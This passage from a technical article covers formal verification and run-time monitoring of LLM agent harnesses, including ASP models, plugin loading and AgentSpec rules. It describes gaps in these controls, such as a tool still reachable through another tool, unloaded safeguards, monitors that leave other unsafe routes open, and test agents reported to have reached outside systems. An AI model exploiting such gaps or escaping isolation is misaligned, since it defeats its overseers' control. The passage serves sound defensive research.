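$$\Box(B\,can\_leave \rightarrow (B\,found \vee B\,area\_empty)).$$

The verification used AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's own code. At each location, AJPF explored both the case where the robot's sensors report a survivor and the case where they don't. The result therefore holds for any combination of sensor reports, including wrong ones. If the sensors miss a survivor buried under rubble, the robot will leave that person behind without violating the property.

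We can prove the stronger property that the robot finds the survivor or the area really is empty if the sensors detect people accurately, the motors carry out the robot's commands, and the program concludes that the area is empty only after the robot has searched all of it. The last condition is needed because a robot that believed the area was empty on arrival would also satisfy the formula above.

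A second robot lifts rubble off survivors. Fisher and colleagues could not prove that it eventually believes a survivor is free, because its sensors might never report that the rubble is gone. They instead proved that if the robot eventually believes the rubble is clear whenever it intends to free someone, then a message about a trapped survivor eventually leads it to believe that the survivor is free. Together with an assumption that the robots' messages arrive, the results for each robot imply that the two work together.

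Guarantees proved under weaker assumptions are weaker but can still be useful. In another case study, Fisher and colleagues examined a satellite that must stay on a given path. Even when they assumed the thrusters could fail beyond repair, the researchers could prove that the satellite eventually either permanently believes it is on the path or has reported a problem to ground control. Failed proofs also exposed real bugs. For example, if a request to change position arrived while the satellite was returning to its path, the agent might try to move to two places at once.

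All this requires an agent whose beliefs engineers can inspect. Fisher and colleagues note that the reasons for a neural network's actions are often opaque. A language model has no list of beliefs that a solver could read, but the harness around it has definite rules, which an engineer can specify.

### When loading a tool changes the rules

A harness can add and remove tools while the agent works, so the rules that govern the agent can change during a run. Ji developed Reconfigurable Action Theories (RAT) to describe this. In RAT, each optional component is a module with its own fluents, actions, laws and list of permitted starting values for its fluents. A configuration records which modules are loaded and which fluents are true.

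The laws in force before a loading step determine whether the harness can load the module and what loading directly changes. The laws in force afterwards determine which facts and constraints hold in the new state. A new module therefore cannot block its own loading with a "nonexecutable" law, but it can with a constraint. In one of Ji's examples, a policy module forbids all states in which the task is finished. If the task is already finished, no permitted state follows, so the policy cannot be loaded in the model. A real harness might load it anyway, so an engineer would have to test whether it does.

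Existing facts persist by inertia, but a new module's fluents have no earlier values, so their starting values come from the module's list. The list may offer several possibilities, such as a connection to an outside service succeeding or failing. When the harness unloads the module, the module's fluents disappear. If the harness reloads the calculator from the earlier example, the calculator is unregistered again and its stored answer is gone.

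When an engineer adds a tool, some existing results may no longer hold. Ji proves that a module leaves the possible outcomes of existing actions unchanged if it only reads existing fluents, changes only its own, and doesn't block any existing action. The full theorem also has technical conditions, for example that the module always has a permitted starting state. A calculator meets these conditions, but a tool that can send payments requires a new safety proof because it changes an existing fluent, whether an invoice is paid.

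Loading order can matter even for modules that have nothing in common. Suppose a module has a fluent x that starts false and a law that x is true if x is true. Under RAT's semantics, x can become true in any later step without another cause. If the harness loads this module first, x may become true while the second module is loading, but if it loads this module last, x is still false when loading finishes. Ji proves that the order makes no difference under certain conditions, one of which excludes such laws.

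### Translating a changing harness into ASP

An ASP program has a fixed set of rules, so the translation includes the rules of all modules from the start. Each module has an additional atom that is true while the module is loaded, and the module's laws apply only then. Fluents of an unloaded module count as false. A separate condition distinguishes "absent" from "false", so that inertia doesn't carry over the value false when the harness loads the module.

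Ji proves the theorem for a fixed sequence of actions, and also a version in which the solver chooses the actions and the answer sets are all runs of a given length. The general translation can be exponentially large because it lists every configuration in which the harness might load a module. Ji's implementation avoids this for modules whose starting values don't depend on the current state.

DeepSeek Harness provides a good example. It has an optional plugin that lets an agent change a file only if the agent has seen the current version. Otherwise, the agent might overwrite a change that someone else has made. The program below is a simplified illustration in the notation of the payment program, with the plugin loaded at the start:

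```
#const n = 3.
step(0..n-1).
action(read).  action(write).  action(external).
action(load).  action(unload).
active(0).

1 { occurs(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- step(T).
:- occurs(load,T),   active(T).
:- occurs(unload,T), not active(T).
:- occurs(write,T),  active(T), not fresh(T).     % the plugin's rule

active(T+1) :- occurs(load,T).
active(T+1) :- active(T), step(T), not occurs(unload,T).

fresh(T+1)  :- active(T), occurs(read,T).
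fresh(T+1)  :- active(T), occurs(write,T).
fresh(T+1)  :- fresh(T), step(T),
               not occurs(external,T), not occurs(unload,T).

unseen(T+1) :- occurs(external,T).
unseen(T+1) :- unseen(T), step(T),
               not occurs(read,T), not occurs(write,T).

violation :- occurs(write,T), unseen(T).
:- not violation.
```

An "external" change is one made by someone other than the agent. `fresh` belongs to the plugin and means that the agent has seen the current version. `unseen` exists only for the check, so it keeps recording external changes after the harness unloads the plugin.

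The solver returns two runs, "unload, external, write" and "external, unload, write". In both, the agent overwrites a change it has not seen. If we delete `action(unload)` from the line, there is no answer set. Induction extends this result to runs of any length, with the condition that the plugin is loaded and that `fresh` and `unseen` are never both true. The protection therefore depends on who can unload the plugin.

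### Predictions and recorded runs

Ji compared RAT models with recorded runs of three official harnesses, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and OpenHands. For each attempt (a single tool call, change to a component or external change to a file), Ji took the configuration just before it and computed the model's prediction twice, once directly from the definitions and once with ASP. A prediction was correct if the model gave exactly the configuration the harness reached, or no next configuration when the harness refused the attempt.

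| Harness | What the tests covered | Attempts | Carried out | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | Loading and unloading the file plugin and other components | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| Pi | A disabled tool, a planning mode, calls through another tool | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| OpenHands | Removing a tool after saving its result | 13 | 12 | 1 |

Both methods predicted all 76 outcomes correctly. The main DeepSeek test includes one of the violations found above. After the harness unloaded the plugin, the test program changed the file from outside, and the agent's next write succeeded without another read. After the harness reloaded the plugin, it refused the next write until the agent had read the file.

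The Pi tests show that removing a tool from the model's list does not always prevent its use. Pi refused a direct call to a search tool that was not on the list, but allowed another tool to call it. The indirect call failed only when the server withdrew the search tool. Unloading a component stops further use of it but does not undo its earlier effects. In the OpenHands test, the agent could still read a report containing an arithmetic tool's result after the harness removed the tool.

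These tests are good evidence that the models correctly describe the tested versions in the tested situations, but they cover little beyond that. The models are small, with only seven possible contents for the file in the DeepSeek model and a single input for the arithmetic tool in the OpenHands model. The tests followed fixed sequences, and a harness may behave differently in an untested sequence or after an update. An engineer could extend the comparison by having the solver list all short runs of the specification and replaying each one on the harness. Trying actions that the specification forbids would also be important, because a harness that allows more than its specification can be unsafe even when the proof is correct.

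### How large the models can be

Ji also measured how ASP performs on larger models, using clingo on a Mac mini with limits of 20 minutes and 8 GB of memory. In one group of tests, an agent had to load, use and unload a number of tools. The solver either followed a given sequence of actions or had to find a suitable one.

| Tools | Following a given sequence | Finding a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 9.4 s | 194.8 s |
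| 128 | 112.2 s | over 20 minutes |
| 256 | out of memory | out of memory |

With 256 tools, the program ran out of memory during grounding. Grounding was also the main obstacle in tests where the agent chose among optional services. With 240 services, grounding took 202 of the 206 seconds needed to follow a given sequence.

A third group of tests is the most relevant to safety proofs, because some of its problems had no solution. Each job needed its own workspace, which the agent had to load first. With 20 jobs and 20 workspaces, the solver found a plan in 2.2 seconds. With 10 jobs and nine workspaces, it took 135 seconds to prove that no plan existed, and with 12 jobs and 11 workspaces it had no answer after 20 minutes. A person can tell by counting that 11 workspaces are too few for 12 jobs, but the solver has to rule out the possible assignments by search. A safety proof likewise has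 to rule out every violating run, so the time a solver takes to find plans is a poor guide to how long a proof will take.

Ji points out a flaw in the comparison. The program for 12 jobs and 11 workspaces required 23 actions, but only 22 are possible because the agent can load each workspace once and assign it once. No run of the required length existed, even without the goal. If this had been a safety check, the proof would have been vacuous.

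A separate program confirmed all 140 runs that the solver returned in these tests, with 12,756 steps in total. In 12 tests, the solver reported that no combination of services met the requirements, and those results have no certificates.

### Allowing for every choice of the language model

A RAT model describes what a harness permits and what each action does, but it doesn't predict which action a language model will choose. A proof that assumes a sensible sequence of actions applies only as long as the language model chooses sensible actions, and a malicious instruction in a document might cause it to choose others.

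The choice rule avoids this assumption by allowing every action at every step. If the solver finds no violation, the result holds for any language model in that harness, including one that follows an attacker's instructions. But the solver also reports violations that the model would almost never commit. For each one, the engineer can either add a rule to the harness or rely, without proof, on the model not to commit it.

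A specification that allows for every choice by the agent must also allow for every argument of a tool call. The file program above does this by leaving out what the agent writes, since the plugin treats all texts alike. The text of a shell command can't be left out in the same way, because the command's effect depends on it. In Pi's planning mode, for example, the harness must detect that a command would create a file before it can refuse the command. A cautious specification could let every shell command have any effect that the operating system permits, but then few safety properties would be provable.

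RAT also allows only one action at a time, so overlapping calls need separate actions for starting and finishing. The harness can load only modules that the engineer has listed in advance, so a proof doesn't cover an agent that writes a new tool or connects to an unknown server. RAT has no built-in way to handle requests that are still running when their tool disappears. Ji warns that a description of a tool's interface is not enough to write its laws, and that formal checks cannot establish that the laws match the software.

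### Checking each action at run time

Software can also check each action just before the agent carries it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language for such rules. One of their examples is about bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent makes a transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the agent, perform a different action or ask the language model to examine its own plan. Asking the model gives no firm guarantee, because it returns the decision to the system the rule is supposed to control.

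Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code, all hazardous actions in household tasks, and all violations in tests of self-driving cars. The checks took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less reliable. In the household tasks, about 96 per cent of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29 per cent of the hazardous actions. The o1 rules kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios.

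If the harness enforces a rule, a proof can rely on that rule without assuming that the agent will follow it. For example, if the harness reliably stops unapproved payments, the engineer can add this rule to the specification as a constraint and let the language model choose freely among the remaining actions. The proof then depends on the rule's condition being evaluated correctly. `is_to_family_member` must distinguish the user's son Bob from a new colleague called Bob, and checking the specification cannot show that it does.

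### A web assistant with an ASP check

ASP itself can do the checking at run time. Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP*, describe an assistant that fills in forms and filters on web pages. The language model never operates the page directly at the start of the process. It first translates the user's request into facts, such as

```
filter_by("category","eq","Coats").
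filter_by("price","lte",1500).
```

The program checks these facts in three stages. The first looks for errors of form. The second compares values with the options and ranges on the page, and can correct spellings. In the third, an ASP solver combines the facts with rules about the page and the user's request. One of these rules rejects filters for columns that don't exist:

```
:- filter_by(C,_,_), not valid_column(C).
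```

Here an answer set means that the request has passed, whereas in a proof by refutation it would mean a violation. The solver checks one request rather than searching through possible runs.

Another constraint requires certain filter values to appear in the user's request. If someone asks for "blue cashmere coats under €1500 for a business meeting" and the model adds a filter for suits, the solver rejects it, even though "Suits" is a valid category. This catches some invented filters, but it only compares words. A filter for blue coats would pass even if the user had asked for any colour except blue, and a correct filter for sweaters might fail if the user had written "jumpers".

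After the check, a planner turns the facts into clicks and entries. A diagram in the paper labels this planner deterministic, but according to the text it uses language models. If the text is right, an error can still arise after the solver approves the request. The last safeguard is the program that operates the page, which clicks only buttons that the page's author marked as safe and leaves the user to click any button that submits something. This safeguard would fail if a "delete" button were wrongly marked as safe. Alviano and colleagues claim that their checks effectively neutralise hallucinations, but they report no measurements and leave a thorough evaluation for future work.

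### Safe actions and completed tasks

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature form of enforcement, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent.

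Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues therefore emphasise the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review calls this the "verifier tax".

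A specification of the harness could reveal such routes before anyone deploys the agent. If the monitor's rules are encoded as constraints, a search for violations returns the unsafe routes they leave open. A search for a run that completes the task shows whether a safe route exists. Even if one exists, the language model may not take it, so tests are still needed to measure the safe success rate.

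Evidence in this field is limited. Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main findings, each of which rests on only one or two studies. They rate AgentSpec and the verifier-tax study at moderate risk of bias, grouping them with studies that used selected benchmarks and that nobody has independently repeated. One reviewer selected the studies, though three others later checked the selection with good agreement.

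### False assumptions about the environment

A run-time check protects only against actions that pass through it. A rule on direct calls to Pi's search tool would miss calls made to it by another tool. The check must also stay in place, unlike DeepSeek's plugin once it is unloaded. The facts the check relies on must still be true when the action happens.

Assumptions about an agent's surroundings can fail in the same way. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test, which they had assumed to be isolated, had reached outside systems. A proof that such an agent can harm only its test environment might be valid for the specification, but it would rest on the false assumption that the agent is isolated. An engineer can replace that assumption with a choice rule that lets the agent connect to outside systems, as with the lost message in the payment example, and then check which safety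 properties still hold.

Ji proposes, but has not tested, a program that compares each step of a running agent with the RAT model. If the agent reaches a state that the model permits but the plan did not predict, the program would check whether the rest of the plan still works from there. If the model doesn't permit the state, someone would have to review the model. The program can detect only discrepancies that the harness records. If a manager withdraws approval but the withdrawal never reaches the payment agent, the harness records an approved payment, and the run looks correct.
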